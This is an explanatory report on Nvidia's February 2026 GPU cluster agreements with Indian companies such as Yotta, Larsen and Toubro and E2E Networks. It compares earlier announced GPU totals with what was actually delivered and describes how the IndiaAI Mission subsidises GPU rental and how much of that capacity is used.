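# Nvidia's February 2026 AI infrastructure agreements in India

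## What Nvidia announced, and the background needed to read it

On 18 February 2026, during the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the American chip designer Nvidia named three Indian companies that would build large computing sites with its processors. They were Yotta Data Services, which runs data centres and a cloud service; Larsen and Toubro, an engineering and construction group; and E2E Networks, a smaller cloud company. Yotta would use the most chips. Puri's post on Nvidia's blog, *India Fuels Its AI Mission With NVIDIA*, gave the number as over 20,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs. Yotta (2026) put it at 20,736, with an investment of more than $2 billion and an opening by August 2026. Nvidia also named Reliance Industries and Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) that day, but in a separate announcement about factory software and automation.

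### GPUs, clusters and AI factories

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a processor that does many calculations at once. Engineers first designed such chips to draw images on screens, but AI also needs this ability. A language model is, mechanically, a very large collection of numbers called parameters. To produce a word, the computer multiplies tables of these parameters by tables that represent the text so far. Each cell of the result depends on only one row from one table and one column from the other, so a chip can calculate thousands of cells at once. *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026), a set of notes on a chapter of the online book *How to Scale Your Model*, describes the modern AI GPU as essentially a set of cores that specialise in multiplying these tables, attached to fast memory.

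One GPU has too little memory for a large model. In January 2026 E2E bought 1,024 of Nvidia's B200s, an earlier Blackwell chip than the one Yotta chose. DSIJ's *Larsen & Toubro-Backed AI-Company Announces Procurement of NVIDIA B200 GPU Clusters* (2026) gives their combined memory as about 184 terabytes, or roughly 180 gigabytes per chip. The larger of two models from the Indian start-up Sarvam AI has 105 billion parameters, which take up 210 gigabytes at two bytes each, so the model does not fit on one B200 even before training begins. Training, in which the computer adjusts the parameters by working through huge amounts of text, needs several times more memory.

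Ten or twenty chips would get around that, but time is the bigger problem. According to Nvidia, Sarvam trained on more than 4,096 H100 GPUs, from the generation before Blackwell, and training speed rose almost in proportion to the number of GPUs. If it rose exactly in proportion, a month of work on 4,096 GPUs would take one GPU about 341 years.

Chips that share a job have to exchange results constantly, so they need a very fast network. GPUs joined this way form a cluster; Yotta calls its planned one a supercluster. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) counts only the chips on a single continuous campus as one system. According to the paper, a poor network leaves processors underused, although the owner can usually replace it for about 10 to 20% of the system's total cost. In the paper's data, the leading system in March 2025 was Colossus, owned by the American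 company xAI, with 200,000 chips and about $7 billion of hardware. Yotta's plan has roughly a tenth as many chips, of a newer and faster type.

Colossus also needed about 300 megawatts (MW) of power. A megawatt is a million watts, and data centre companies usually state a site's size in megawatts because electricity limits how much equipment it can run. For Colossus, that is 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, networking and the rest of each server, or about 670 chips per megawatt. This ratio is only a rough guide for newer GPUs that use more power, but it helps in estimating the scale of Larsen and Toubro's February plans, which were stated in megawatts without a GPU count.

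"AI factory" is Nvidia's term. Nvidia's *What Is an AI Factory?* defines it as specialised computing infrastructure for the whole life of an AI model, from preparing data through training to inference (running the finished model for users). Unlike an ordinary data centre, which handles general computing, an AI factory produces tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, and its operator judges it by how many it produces. Fierce Network's *What is an AI factory?* dates the spread of the phrase to June 2024, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that several companies would build such sites with Nvidia equipment.

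The definition sets no minimum size. Puri used "AI factory" for all three Indian partners, although E2E was installing one cluster in another company's building and Larsen and Toubro was talking about a gigawatt (1,000 MW). In the February announcements, it is safest to read the term as "data centre with many Nvidia GPUs".

### Four roles, and who fills them

Each of these deals involves four kinds of business. A chip supplier designs and sells the GPUs. A data centre owner provides the building, power and cooling. A cloud provider runs the GPUs and rents out time on them, and an end customer uses that time to train or run a model. One company can fill several of these roles, and the GPUs may belong to a company that fills none of them. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of GPU clusters, records who owns the hardware and notes that the owner may be neither the building's owner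 nor the organisation that rents the cluster for years at a time.

Sarvam's models are an example of this chain. Nvidia supplied the H100s, Yotta, one of Nvidia's cloud partners, provided GPU time, and Sarvam was the end customer. Public money was also involved. According to Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*, all the training took place in India, on computing capacity provided under the government's IndiaAI Mission.

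Yotta fills two of the roles. It owns data centres at Greater Noida, near Delhi, and at Navi Mumbai, and it rents out GPUs through Shakti Cloud. Nvidia supplies the chips throughout and is also a Yotta customer. Nvidia's cloud service, DGX Cloud, runs partly on GPUs that other companies own and house, and Nvidia agreed to take capacity in Yotta's new cluster for four years in a deal worth over $1 billion.

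Such a contract matters because a GPU cluster without customers earns nothing. In a policy brief about AI "gigafactories", the think tank interface described two ways GPU clusters make money. An operator can sign one anchor customer, often a leading AI developer, that keeps the machines busy, or it can rent capacity on demand to many smaller clients. Yotta planned to do both, with DGX Cloud as an anchor customer and Shakti Cloud charging by use.

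Larsen and Toubro took part in the summit as a builder and owner of data centres. *L&T Teaming with NVIDIA to Build India's Largest Gigawatt-Scale AI Factory* (Larsen and Toubro, 2026) lists two sites, a campus in Chennai and a data centre then under construction in Mumbai. The intended customers ranged from Indian manufacturers and banks to "hyperscalers", the handful of companies that run the world's largest clouds. The group also wanted to use the capacity for its own AI agents. By August its role had widened. Larsen and Toubro (2026) announced that a subsidiary, LTN Compute, would deploy GPUs in Chennai for Together AI, an American cloud company.

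E2E is a cloud provider that sells GPU time through a platform called TIR. Its new cluster is in the Chennai data centre of Vyoma, the data centre business of Larsen and Toubro, which also backs E2E. Angel One's *E2E Networks Signs MoU with Larsen and Toubro-Vyoma* describes a February 2026 memorandum under which E2E would sell time on GPUs that Vyoma owns, subject to a final agreement. A count of GPUs by company could therefore include the same machines twice, once under their owner and once under the cloud provider that sells time on them.

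### The summit and the IndiaAI Mission

The Indian government hosted the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Digital India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a government page, lists the dates as 16 to 21 February and reports attendance of about 600,000, with delegations from more than 100 countries. Another government page, NeGD's *AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes with Adoption of New Delhi Declaration*, lists only 18 and 19 February, presumably leaving out the exhibition and side events. The summit was the first in the Global South and the fourth in a series that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and continued in Seoul and Paris.

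The summit's diplomatic result was a non-binding declaration, which 88 countries and international organisations had adopted by the close, according to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026). Ashwini Vaishnaw, the electronics minister, expected over $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years. Among the many business announcements, Reliance pledged $110 billion over seven years and the Adani Group, another Indian conglomerate, pledged $100 billion by 2035. Together these pledges exceed $200 billion, but they run over much longer periods than the minister's forecast, so the figures are not directly comparable.

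Nvidia's partners also had competition. *AI investments surge in India as tech leaders convene for Delhi summit* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the investment firm Blackstone was leading a $600 million investment in Neysa, an Indian cloud start-up, to help it deploy more than 20,000 GPUs. That GPU count is easy to mistake for Yotta's. Nvidia's rival AMD agreed with TCS to deploy up to 200 MW of AI capacity.

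India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, a national AI programme, on 7 March 2024, before the summit. PMIndia's *Cabinet Approves Ambitious IndiaAI Mission to Strengthen the AI Innovation Ecosystem* gives its budget as ₹10,371.92 crore. A crore is ten million, so this is about ₹104 billion, or a little over $1 billion. The programme runs for five years and has seven parts, including datasets, training courses, finance for start-ups and the development of Indian AI models. Computing takes the largest share by a wide margin, at ₹4,563.36 crore, or 44% of the total, according to figures the government gave to the upper house of parliament, the Rajya Sabha (2024).

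The cabinet's original target was 10,000 or more GPUs, built through public-private partnership. In practice, private companies own the machines and the Mission subsidises their use by Indian start-ups and researchers. Of the four roles, the Mission comes closest to a customer who pays on behalf of others. Yotta promised the Mission over 10,000 GPUs from the new cluster, which are included in the 20,736.

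Larsen and Toubro placed its venture "under the IndiaAI Mission" and called it sovereign, a word used in nearly all of these announcements. The company meant that customers could keep important data and models in India and do the computing there, though the chips and much of the software would still come from Nvidia.

### Announced, ordered, delivered, live

GPU capacity passes through four stages. It is announced when a company states a plan, ordered when there is a contract to buy the chips, delivered when the hardware reaches the site, and live when customers can use it.

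Suppose a company announces a cluster of 10,000 GPUs in January and signs a contract for 6,000 in March. By September, 2,500 have arrived. The company has installed, connected and tested 1,000 of them, which customers now rent, and the other 1,500 are waiting for cooling equipment. A journalist writing in September could truthfully report any of these four totals, but customers can use only 1,000 GPUs. Adding the totals together would be worse, because it would count those 1,000 GPUs four times.

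Projects run late or shrink between the stages. An announcement doesn't commit anyone to buy anything, and an order depends on financing and the supplier's queue. Delivered chips earn no rent until power, cooling and network are ready, but interest is still due on the loans that paid for them. A GPU count given without its stage could therefore refer to chips that are already earning rent or chips that someone only intends to buy.

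Epoch AI lists a system as existing only when more than 80% of its GPUs are available for use, so the imaginary cluster of 10,000 GPUs would not qualify until more than 8,000 were available. Pilz and colleagues left 113 planned systems out of their analysis. Their confirmed operational systems held about 830,000 H100 and H200 GPUs, and the planned ones would have added another 920,000 H100s, more than doubling the total.

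The February announcements mixed the stages. Yotta's release was fairly careful. It counted over 10,000 GPUs as live and another 8,000 as due within the next quarter, and it used the future tense for the 20,736-GPU cluster. Puri described the same cluster as infrastructure "powered by" over 20,000 GPUs, which reads as though they were already running. Within days, Computer Weekly's *Nvidia backs India's sovereign AI push with gigawatt-scale infrastructure* reported that Yotta "has deployed" them, although no new chips had been added.

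E2E's case was the opposite, because older news was taken as new. Its shares rose 16% on reports of a partnership with Nvidia, and the National Stock Exchange asked for an explanation. E2E Networks replied the same day, in *Clarification/Confirmation on news item appearing in media* (2026), that it had made no new arrangement with Nvidia and had already disclosed its purchase of B200 GPUs on 9 January. E2E had far fewer chips than Yotta's 20,736, but they were further along, and by 29 May E2E Networks (2026) was describing a B200 cluster on its platform as newly deployed. Larsen and Toubro was at the earliest stage of the three, and its own release used the term "proposed venture".

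## Nvidia's earlier agreements in India, 2023 to 2025, and what was delivered

Nvidia had announced large computing projects in India well before the 2026 summit. It announced the first two agreements, with Reliance Industries and the Tata group, on 8 September 2023. Yotta announced a large order of H100s that December, and Nvidia held its own summit in Mumbai in October 2024. Yotta's GPUs arrived late and in smaller numbers than promised. In February 2026, Yotta had about a third of the total it had planned for the end of 2025. There is no evidence that anyone delivered the two supercomputers announced with Reliance and Tata.

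### Reliance and Tata, September 2023

Under the Reliance agreement, the two companies would develop a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others can adapt) trained on India's languages, and build computing infrastructure "over an order of magnitude more powerful" than India's fastest supercomputer at the time (NVIDIA, 2023). Nvidia would provide access to DGX Cloud and to the GH200, a module that combines a Hopper GPU, the same generation as the H100, with a central processor designed by Nvidia. Jio, Reliance's telecom arm, would run the project and offer AI services to its 450 million customers. Nvidia's examples of uses included weather and crop prices for farmers in their own languages, medical diagnosis where no doctor is available, and better cyclone forecasts.

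The announcement gave a size only for the data centres, which would "eventually expand to 2,000 MW". That is nearly seven times the power that xAI's Colossus needed. Nvidia gave no number of chips, cost or date. The trade publication DCD covered both agreements in *Nvidia partners with Reliance Jio for 2000MW of AI data centers* and noted that it had asked the company for timelines.

The Tata agreement was even less specific. NVIDIA (2023) announced a GH200 supercomputer with "best in class" performance. Tata Communications, the group's network company, would develop an AI cloud with Nvidia. TCS, the group's IT services company, would build applications on the new systems and train its 600,000 employees in AI. This announcement included no size, cost or date either.

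Outsiders can check very little of what Reliance did next. The best evidence comes from June 2025, when the head of the IndiaAI Mission met the cloud companies that had promised it GPUs. Inc42's *Over 17K GPUs Installed Under IndiaAI Mission*, which drew on a report in the Economic Times, listed Jio as one of two providers that had yet to deploy any. Jio was still buying 752 H200s, a later Hopper chip, and 268 chips from Nvidia's competitor AMD. That order of about a thousand chips fell far short of the 2023 project, but the meeting dealt only with GPUs promised to the Mission, so Jio may have had others for its own use.

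Tata Communications made more progress. By October 2024 it was starting what Nvidia called a large-scale deployment of Hopper GPUs for its public cloud, and it planned to add Blackwell chips in 2025. Nvidia gave no GPU numbers. Inc42 named Tata Communications as one of the Mission's providers but did not report how many GPUs it had installed. There is some evidence that the cloud half of the Tata agreement was being delivered, but none for the GH200 supercomputer.

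### Yotta's H100s

Yotta's promises are easier to check because they came with numbers and dates. In late 2023 the company had about 700 GPUs, according to the Indian technology site AIM, which interviewed Yotta's managing director, Sunil Gupta. On 5 December Yotta (2023) announced that it had placed "a large order" for H100s, but did not state in the release how many it had ordered. It planned to have 4,096 GPUs running by January 2024, 16,384 by June 2024 and 32,768 by the end of 2025. The first 16,384 would go into its Navi Mumbai data centre, and a second cluster of similar size would follow at Greater Noida.

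No GPUs arrived in January. Yotta (2024) still described Shakti Cloud as "powered by more than 16,000" H100s in an invitation to an Nvidia conference on 1 March 2024. The first batch, of just over 4,000, reached Navi Mumbai on 14 March. Yotta (2024) announced the delivery on 19 March and called Shakti Cloud the tenth fastest supercomputer in the world. In April, Gupta told Business Standard that the batch would go live by 15 May and that customers had already booked all of it (Mishra, *Data centre operator Yotta plans capacity booster for AI efforts*). If Yotta met that date, its first GPUs went live about four months late.

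By then Gupta was already talking about a second order, for another 16,000 GPUs by March 2025, in a Reuters interview that Connatser relayed in *Nvidia inks order for 16,000 AI GPUs worth $500 million*. The headline is misleading, because Gupta had said only that Yotta would place such an order. He told Mishra that he had "a soft commitment" from Nvidia. The second 16,000 had been announced but not ordered, and there is no sign that Yotta ever bought them as described.

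The rest of the first order did not arrive on time either. In September 2024 Gupta planned to deploy another 8,000 GPUs by November, according to Telecomlive's *Only 25% of Yotta’s GPUs used by Indian firms*. In December he told Grover (2024), in *Yotta to play the Jio model in pricing GPUs*, that the 16,000 GPUs Yotta had ordered made it possibly the ninth or tenth largest cluster in the world outside the big technology companies. That same month Yotta's parent company, Nidar, filed with the American stock market regulator for a planned listing in New York. According to Construction World's *Yotta Data Files for $463M Nasdaq IPO*, the filing showed that Yotta had deployed 4,096 H100s, which was only the first batch.

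Yotta (2025) gave the clearest count in an investor presentation dated October 2025. It had 5,336 GPUs operating in the April to June quarter of 2025 and 8,192 H100s by October, half of the 16,384 it was due to have running sixteen months earlier. The presentation was meant to raise money for the same American listing, which Yotta later gave up in favour of one in India, as Gupta explained in Outlook Business' *Yotta Drops Merger Plan with Cartica, Shifts Focus to India Listing*. A company raising money has every reason to report as many working GPUs as it can, which makes a count so far below the target more believable.

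Yotta may never have placed a firm order for the other 8,000 or so H100s. In an early 2026 interview with Singh, *We will multiply India’s compute capacity 25–30 times*, Gupta described the original purchase as "a large order of 8,000 GPUs" and a $500 million investment. The $500 million figure fits the smaller number. In its presentation, Yotta assumed $47,250 for each H100 with its related equipment, before networking and storage. At that price, 8,192 H100s would cost about $387 million, which leaves room for networking and storage within $500 million, while 16,384 would cost about $774 million. Yotta may have cut the order, or its contract may have covered only the first half from the start.

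Even so, the larger number stayed in circulation. Nvidia credits the service with over 16,000 H100s in an undated case study, *Yotta Built India’s First Sovereign AI Infrastructure With Shakti Cloud*, and on the page for a podcast with Gupta, *Yotta CEO Sunil Gupta on Supercharging India’s Fast-Growing AI Market*. The research firm SemiAnalysis, which tests and rates GPU clouds, also repeated the announced figure. But Nanos, Nishball and Patel write in *Yotta* that they had difficulty testing the service, and they list it among those they could not yet verify.

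The TOP500 list, which ranks supercomputers twice a year by their speed on a standard test, provides one outside measurement. TOP500's *Shakti Cloud, Yotta Data Services Private Limited* has the system in 28th place in November 2025, with 294,336 processor cores. Each server of the listed type has two 56-core central processors and eight H100s, and the list normally counts 132 cores per H100. That makes 1,168 cores per server, so the tested machine probably had 252 servers and 2,016 GPUs. Owners often test only part of what they have, so this result does not conflict with a total of 8,192 GPUs, but it doesn't support the figure of 16,000.

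In February 2026 Yotta counted 10,000 or more GPUs as live, with 8,000 due next. It did not break down either figure by type, but both match the plans in the investor presentation. In those plans, 2,048 H200s were due by December 2025, bringing the total with the H100s to 10,240, and Yotta also expected 8,192 B200s. The live figure is therefore plausible, and it is 31% of the 32,768 GPUs that Yotta had promised for the end of 2025.

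It is harder to accept Gupta's claim in the Singh interview that Yotta owns and operates more than 75% of India's GPU capacity. If Yotta's 10,000 GPUs made up 75% of the total, India would have had about 13,000. Inc42 had reported the previous June that over 17,300 were installed for the IndiaAI Mission alone, although that count includes older and smaller chips that Gupta may have left out.

### The Mumbai summit of October 2024

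While Yotta was waiting for its second batch, Nvidia made its largest claim about India so far. Dhupar wrote in *Open for AI*, a post on Nvidia's blog, that by the end of 2024 Indian companies would have increased the number of Nvidia GPUs in the country nearly tenfold in 18 months. They would add tens of thousands of Hopper GPUs, bringing the total to nearly 180 exaflops. One exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. Dhupar named the companies behind the expansion: Yotta, Tata Communications, E2E Networks and Netweb, an Indian manufacturer that was building servers around the GH200.

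Nobody outside Nvidia can check the tenfold increase, because Dhupar gave no starting number. That number was probably small, since Yotta had only about 700 GPUs in late 2023. In a second post on the same blog, *'India Should Manufacture Its Own AI,' Declares NVIDIA CEO*, Caulfield left out the 18-month period and wrote that deployments would grow "nearly 10x by year's end", which would mean a nearly tenfold rise in a little over two months.

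The exaflops figure is also hard to interpret. Yotta had advertised 16 exaflops for 16,384 H100s, or about a thousandth of an exaflop per chip. At that rate, 180 exaflops would take about 184,000 GPUs, far more than the "tens of thousands" in the same announcement. Nvidia presumably assumed a lower numerical precision. A chip does more calculations per second when each number has fewer digits, so a total in exaflops means little unless the precision is given.

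Later counts make even the figure of tens of thousands doubtful. Yotta, the first company on Dhupar's list, had 4,096 H100s deployed at the end of 2024. Six months later, all the IndiaAI Mission's providers together had installed about 17,300 GPUs of every type. Companies also had GPUs outside the Mission, so Nvidia's total could still have been right, but Nvidia never published a count to check it against.

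On stage at the summit, Jensen Huang told Mukesh Ambani, the chairman of Reliance, that India "should manufacture its own AI" and "should not export data to import intelligence." He pointed to India's large population, huge amounts of data and strength in software. If Indian data goes abroad to train foreign models, and Indians then pay to use those models, most of the value is added elsewhere. Building data centres in India could keep more of that value in the country. Ambani agreed, and predicted that India would be "one of the biggest intelligence markets".

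Huang was arguing for something his company sells. India would be manufacturing the output of AI models, on imported Nvidia chips. The month before, Gupta had told the Economic Times that companies abroad were using about 75% of Yotta's H100s, because the West had a more advanced AI industry and so more demand. At that point India was mostly exporting computing time. Gupta defended the purchase by saying it had made a domestic market possible. He told Grover that an Indian start-up could now rent 1,000 GPUs for just two weeks, which would otherwise have cost it millions of dollars.

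Huang and Ambani also spoke of their joint work on AI infrastructure, but Nvidia gave no progress report on the 2,000 MW announced the year before. The concrete news about Reliance concerned software. *India Manufacturers Build Factory Digital Twins With NVIDIA AI and Omniverse* described how Reliance was using Omniverse, Nvidia's simulation software, to plan a solar panel factory at Jamnagar. It also listed TCS as a developer of similar tools for manufacturers. *World's Greatest Upskill*, which covered TCS and three other IT services companies, reported that TCS had trained more than 50,000 people in AI, about a twelfth of the workforce named in the 2023 agreement. Reliance and TCS were therefore already closer to their February 2026 role in factory software than to the supercomputers of the 2023 agreements.

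### GPUs without users

Some of the GPUs that did arrive stood idle. According to the December 2024 filing, clients were using 1,752 of Yotta's 4,096 H100s, or 43%, although Gupta had described the whole batch as booked in April. Yotta's revenue from AI services, $18.1 million in the year to March 2025, is consistent with this low usage. At $1.80 per GPU per hour, the lowest price Gupta had quoted to Mishra, renting out all 4,096 GPUs continuously from mid-May 2024 to the end of March 2025 would have earned about $57 million, roughly three times as much. Yotta acknowledged in its presentation that AI services had performed below its original projections.

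By October 2025 Yotta was reporting contracts for all 8,192 H100s, worth about $121 million a year. The IndiaAI Mission had contracted for 5,832 of them, so government demand had made up for much of the shortfall in private demand.

The Mission had trouble finding users as well. In March 2026 only a fifth of the GPUs offered through its online portal were in use, according to Telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out*, which attributes this to long deployment times, slow allocation and customers' lack of money. Another reason, according to The Ken, an Indian business publication, is that many start-ups choose Microsoft, Amazon or Google because their venture capital funding comes with credits for those companies' clouds. The owner of a GPU may therefore be paid under a contract with the Mission even if nobody trains a model on it.

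The June 2025 meeting showed that delivery was uneven among the providers. Inc42 reported that Yotta had installed half of the GPUs it had committed to the Mission, including 1,504 H100s for Sarvam. Another 2,592 were on site in Navi Mumbai but still being tested, and Yotta was due to hand them over by 10 July. CtrlS, a data centre company, had shown purchase orders but had not confirmed any installation. Yotta, Jio, CtrlS and NextGen Cloud had not answered Inc42's questions when it published.

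E2E did answer, saying that it had made all 1,256 of its promised GPUs available on the first day, whereas competitors had offered purchase orders. Of E2E's GPUs, 956 were H100s or H200s and the rest were older or smaller chips. E2E had promised less than a third as many GPUs as Yotta, and had committed ones it could provide at once.

### Promises and results

The table compares the main promises with the stage each had reached by February 2026.

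| Announced | Promise | Stage reached by February 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Reliance: GH200 infrastructure, in data centres growing "eventually" to 2,000 MW; no date | Announced. No evidence of delivery | NVIDIA; Inc42 |
| September 2023 | Tata: GH200 supercomputer and an AI cloud; no size or date | Supercomputer: announced, no evidence of delivery. Cloud: Hopper deployment starting in October 2024, size unknown | NVIDIA; Dhupar |
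| December 2023 | Yotta: 4,096 GPUs live by January 2024 | Delivered in March 2024; deployed by December 2024 | Yotta; Construction World |
| December 2023 | Yotta: 16,384 GPUs live by June 2024 | 8,192 H100s live by October 2025. No evidence that the other H100s arrived | Yotta; Yotta |
| December 2023 | Yotta: 32,768 GPUs by the end of 2025 | Over 10,000 live in February 2026 | Yotta; Yotta |
| Early 2024 | Yotta: a second order of 16,000 GPUs by March 2025 | Announced. No evidence of an order on these terms | Connatser; Mishra |
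| October 2024 | Nvidia's partners: tens of thousands of Hopper GPUs by the end of 2024 | Partly live. No published count | Dhupar |
| By June 2025 | E2E: 1,256 GPUs for the IndiaAI Mission | All live, according to E2E | Inc42 |

### Reading the 2026 figures

Yotta and Nvidia both wrote about 16,000 H100s in the present tense at times when the actual number was zero, 4,096 or 8,192. Nvidia's statements are not independent confirmation of Yotta's, because Nvidia sells the chips and benefits from the same publicity. Filings, investor documents and government reviews gave lower numbers each time, and they are also better sources on the 20,736-GPU cluster.

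The timetable for that cluster was far more demanding than any Yotta had met before. Yotta brought about 10,000 GPUs into service between March 2024, when the first H100s arrived, and February 2026, or some 450 a month. To meet its new targets, it had to add nearly 29,000 in six months, or about 4,800 a month. GPUs arrive in large batches, so monthly averages somewhat overstate the difficulty, but a pace more than ten times as fast leaves little room for a delay like the one that held up the first 4,096.

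Yotta's four-year contract with Nvidia for the new cluster was one good reason to expect a better result this time. In 2024 Yotta bought chips before it had steady customers, and even in October 2025 most of its H100 contracts ran for a year or less. By the time of the new contract, Nvidia's DGX Cloud had been running on Yotta's GPUs for about a year. A lender can count the contract income when assessing a loan, and Nvidia has its own reasons to want its chips installed on time. The contract makes idle GPUs less likely, at least in Nvidia's part of the cluster. It helps much less with the roughly 10,000 GPUs set aside for the IndiaAI Mission, which still had too few users in March 2026.

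The longer-range targets deserve the least weight. In October 2025 Yotta projected that it would have 34,816 GPUs in March 2026 and 84,816 in September. Nearly half of the March figure was 16,384 B200s under a revenue-sharing arrangement with an outside investor, and the September figure added 50,000 GPUs for which Yotta had only the "capacity to install". Yotta left both additions out of its base-case forecast. In February 2026 it promised more than 80,000 GPUs by the financial year ending in March 2027, up to six months later than it had projected. Reliance set no deadline for its 2,000 MW, so no delay can be measured, and the same is true of any gigawatts announced in 2026 without a date.

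## Indian subsidies and US export rules, 2024 to 2026

The companies in the February 2026 announcements depended on the Indian and US governments. India subsidizes GPU rental for many start-ups and researchers, and the United States decides whether Nvidia may ship the chips. India's subsidy scheme has attracted far more GPUs than users. The United States planned to cap India's chip purchases, dropped that plan, and then turned to checks on who rents the chips.

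### How cloud companies join the IndiaAI scheme

Private cloud companies own almost all the GPUs in the IndiaAI scheme and rent them out at a fixed hourly price. One exception is a system of about 1.1 exaflops that the government has ordered for its own data centre in Delhi.

The electronics ministry, MeitY, invited applications on 16 August 2024. Nineteen companies applied, and ten, including Yotta, E2E, Jio and Tata Communications, passed the technical review, according to MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025). Each company then quoted an hourly price for every type of GPU it wanted to offer. The lowest bid, known as L1, becomes the scheme's price for that type. The lowest bidder joins first, and the others can join if they match its price. Approval lasts three years, with a possible fourth.

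E2E made the lowest bids for the H100 SXM, the version that goes into eight-GPU servers, at ₹170 an hour on demand and ₹139 an hour on a six-month term. Yotta had many more H100s but had to match E2E's prices to get the scheme's customers. Its contract with Sarvam seems to use the six-month price. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* puts the cost of Sarvam's 4,096 H100s from Yotta at ₹246.71 crore. The personal website veda.ng, citing press reports, gives the term as six months, which works out to about ₹139 per GPU per hour over 180 days.

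Companies can apply to join every quarter, but MeitY's *Democratization of AI Infrastructure* (2025) specifies that new bids must not exceed the existing lowest price, so prices cannot rise. In the second round, Cyfuture offered the H100 SXM at ₹153, exactly 10% below E2E's price, according to Press Information Bureau's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025). It also bid exactly 10% below the earlier on-demand price for single chips of several other types, including Nvidia's L40S and Intel's Gaudi 2. Cyfuture probably based its bids more on competitors' prices than on its own costs.

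The ministry's advertised discounts are less reliable than the prices. In January 2025 it calculated a discount of 65% for one H100 SXM and 88% for a set of eight, although E2E bid ₹170 per GPU per hour for both. The discounts differed because the ministry used a market price of ₹480 an hour for the single chip and about ₹1,400 per GPU for the set.

### What a start-up pays

Start-ups, small businesses, researchers, students and government bodies can apply. IndiaAI publishes separate criteria for each group on the scheme's website. A researcher can qualify with 150 citations, for example. The criteria for companies include government recognition as a start-up, experience in AI, and either annual revenue of ₹5 million or funding of ₹10 million.

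An applicant registers with a government digital identity, and officials check the documents. The applicant then submits a project proposal with a draft bill. According to IndiaAI, the system automatically approves requests for fewer than 5,000 GPU hours (one GPU hour is one GPU used for one hour). A committee decides on larger requests once a month. Successful applicants have 30 days to start using the service and pay their share of the cost directly to the cloud company.

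The government normally pays up to 40% of the cost. Suppose a start-up rents one server with eight H100 SXMs for 30 days, which is 5,760 GPU hours. At the one-month price from May 2025, the bill for the GPUs is:

| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Full price | 5,760 hours × ₹134.10 | ₹772,416 |
| Government's share | 40% | ₹308,966 |
| Start-up's share | 60% | ₹463,450 |

The start-up pays about ₹80 per GPU hour, or about $4,900 in total at the August 2026 exchange rate. It needs the committee's approval because the request exceeds 5,000 GPU hours. Renting the same server for 26 days would take 4,992 GPU hours and get automatic approval, but the start-up might have to pay the higher on-demand price.

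The government usually advertises a lower price of around ₹65 an hour, which is an average over all the types of GPU, many of them older or smaller than the H100. IANS's *IndiaAI Mission*, which reports a ministerial reply from July 2025, gives the subsidised price of an H100 as ₹92 an hour. This matches the on-demand price of ₹153 less 40%. Yotta made the lowest bid for the B200, a Blackwell chip, at ₹323, so a start-up with the full subsidy would pay about ₹194 an hour, roughly three times the advertised average.

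Developers of foundation models may get more than 40%. Outlook Business, citing a Moneycontrol report, puts their subsidy at 100%, but it also gives Sarvam's subsidy as ₹98.68 crore, which is exactly 40% of its bill. The government may be covering the rest in return for shares. According to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*, the government was set to acquire 1 to 2% of the company through convertible instruments linked to the computing support, in a funding round that valued Sarvam at $1.5 billion. Sarvam's whole bill, about $26 million, is 1.7% of that valuation, and the 40% subsidy is 0.7%. The reported stake therefore fits better with the government covering the full bill, although this is an inference from the figures.

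### GPUs offered and GPUs used

The government usually describes the scheme's GPUs as "onboarded", meaning a provider has committed them at the agreed price. Some were running before the scheme began, and others had yet to arrive. In February 2025 the first ten bidders offered 18,693 GPUs, of which 14,461 were already installed, according to MeitY's *Current Status of AI Hardware Infrastructure* (2025). By March the ministry counted only 14,517 GPUs at the lowest-bid prices, perhaps because some bidders had not agreed to match those prices.

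The second round brought the total to 34,333 GPUs at the end of May 2025. In June, Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission* reported that about half were installed. First-round companies had until 7 August to finish, according to Indian Infrastructure's *More than 17,000 GPUs installed under IndiaAI Mission* (2025). IANS (2026) reported on 25 March that a minister had given the lower house of parliament the latest exact count, 38,231.

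| Date | GPUs | What the number counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February 2025 | 18,693 | Offers from first-round bidders | MeitY |
| 21 March 2025 | 14,517 | Offers at the lowest-bid prices | MeitY |
| 30 May 2025 | 34,333 | Offers from both rounds | Press Information Bureau |
| June 2025 | Over 17,300 | GPUs on site and installed | Outlook Business |
| July 2025 | 34,381 | GPUs "onboarded" | IANS |
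| 25 March 2026 | 38,231 | GPUs "onboarded" | IANS |

There is no comparable series for GPU use. The most detailed figures come from a letter that IndiaAI sent to its providers, which the Economic Times reported and veda.ng summarises. The companies had committed 33,099 GPUs, and IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 of them to projects. Users were running 7,418, or 22% of the GPUs committed, which is close to the one-fifth that Telecomlive reported in March 2026.

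Officials mostly report the number of projects. By March the government had approved 190. Government bodies ran 78 of them, start-ups and small businesses 46, early-stage start-ups 30, and academics and researchers 27. By August the total had risen to 237, with 9.318 million GPU hours approved, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). Those hours alone would keep 38,231 GPUs busy for about ten days.

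However, the total of 9.318 million hours for all 237 projects probably covers ordinary projects and excludes the foundation models, which are the largest users. Sarvam's 4,096 GPUs would use 17.7 million hours in six months, nearly twice that total. The subsidy allocated also suggests much more use. A copy of IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users* from May 2026 lists a total of about ₹1,326 crore, but even if the government paid the full B200 price for all 9.318 million hours, the cost would be only about ₹301 crore.

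By 9 February 2026, IndiaAI had received ₹400.94 crore for all its programmes, or 3.9% of the Mission's budget, according to veda.ng, which cites a reply to the upper house. The share is low partly because the Mission pays for computing as users consume it, rather than when it is allocated, so spending starts slowly.

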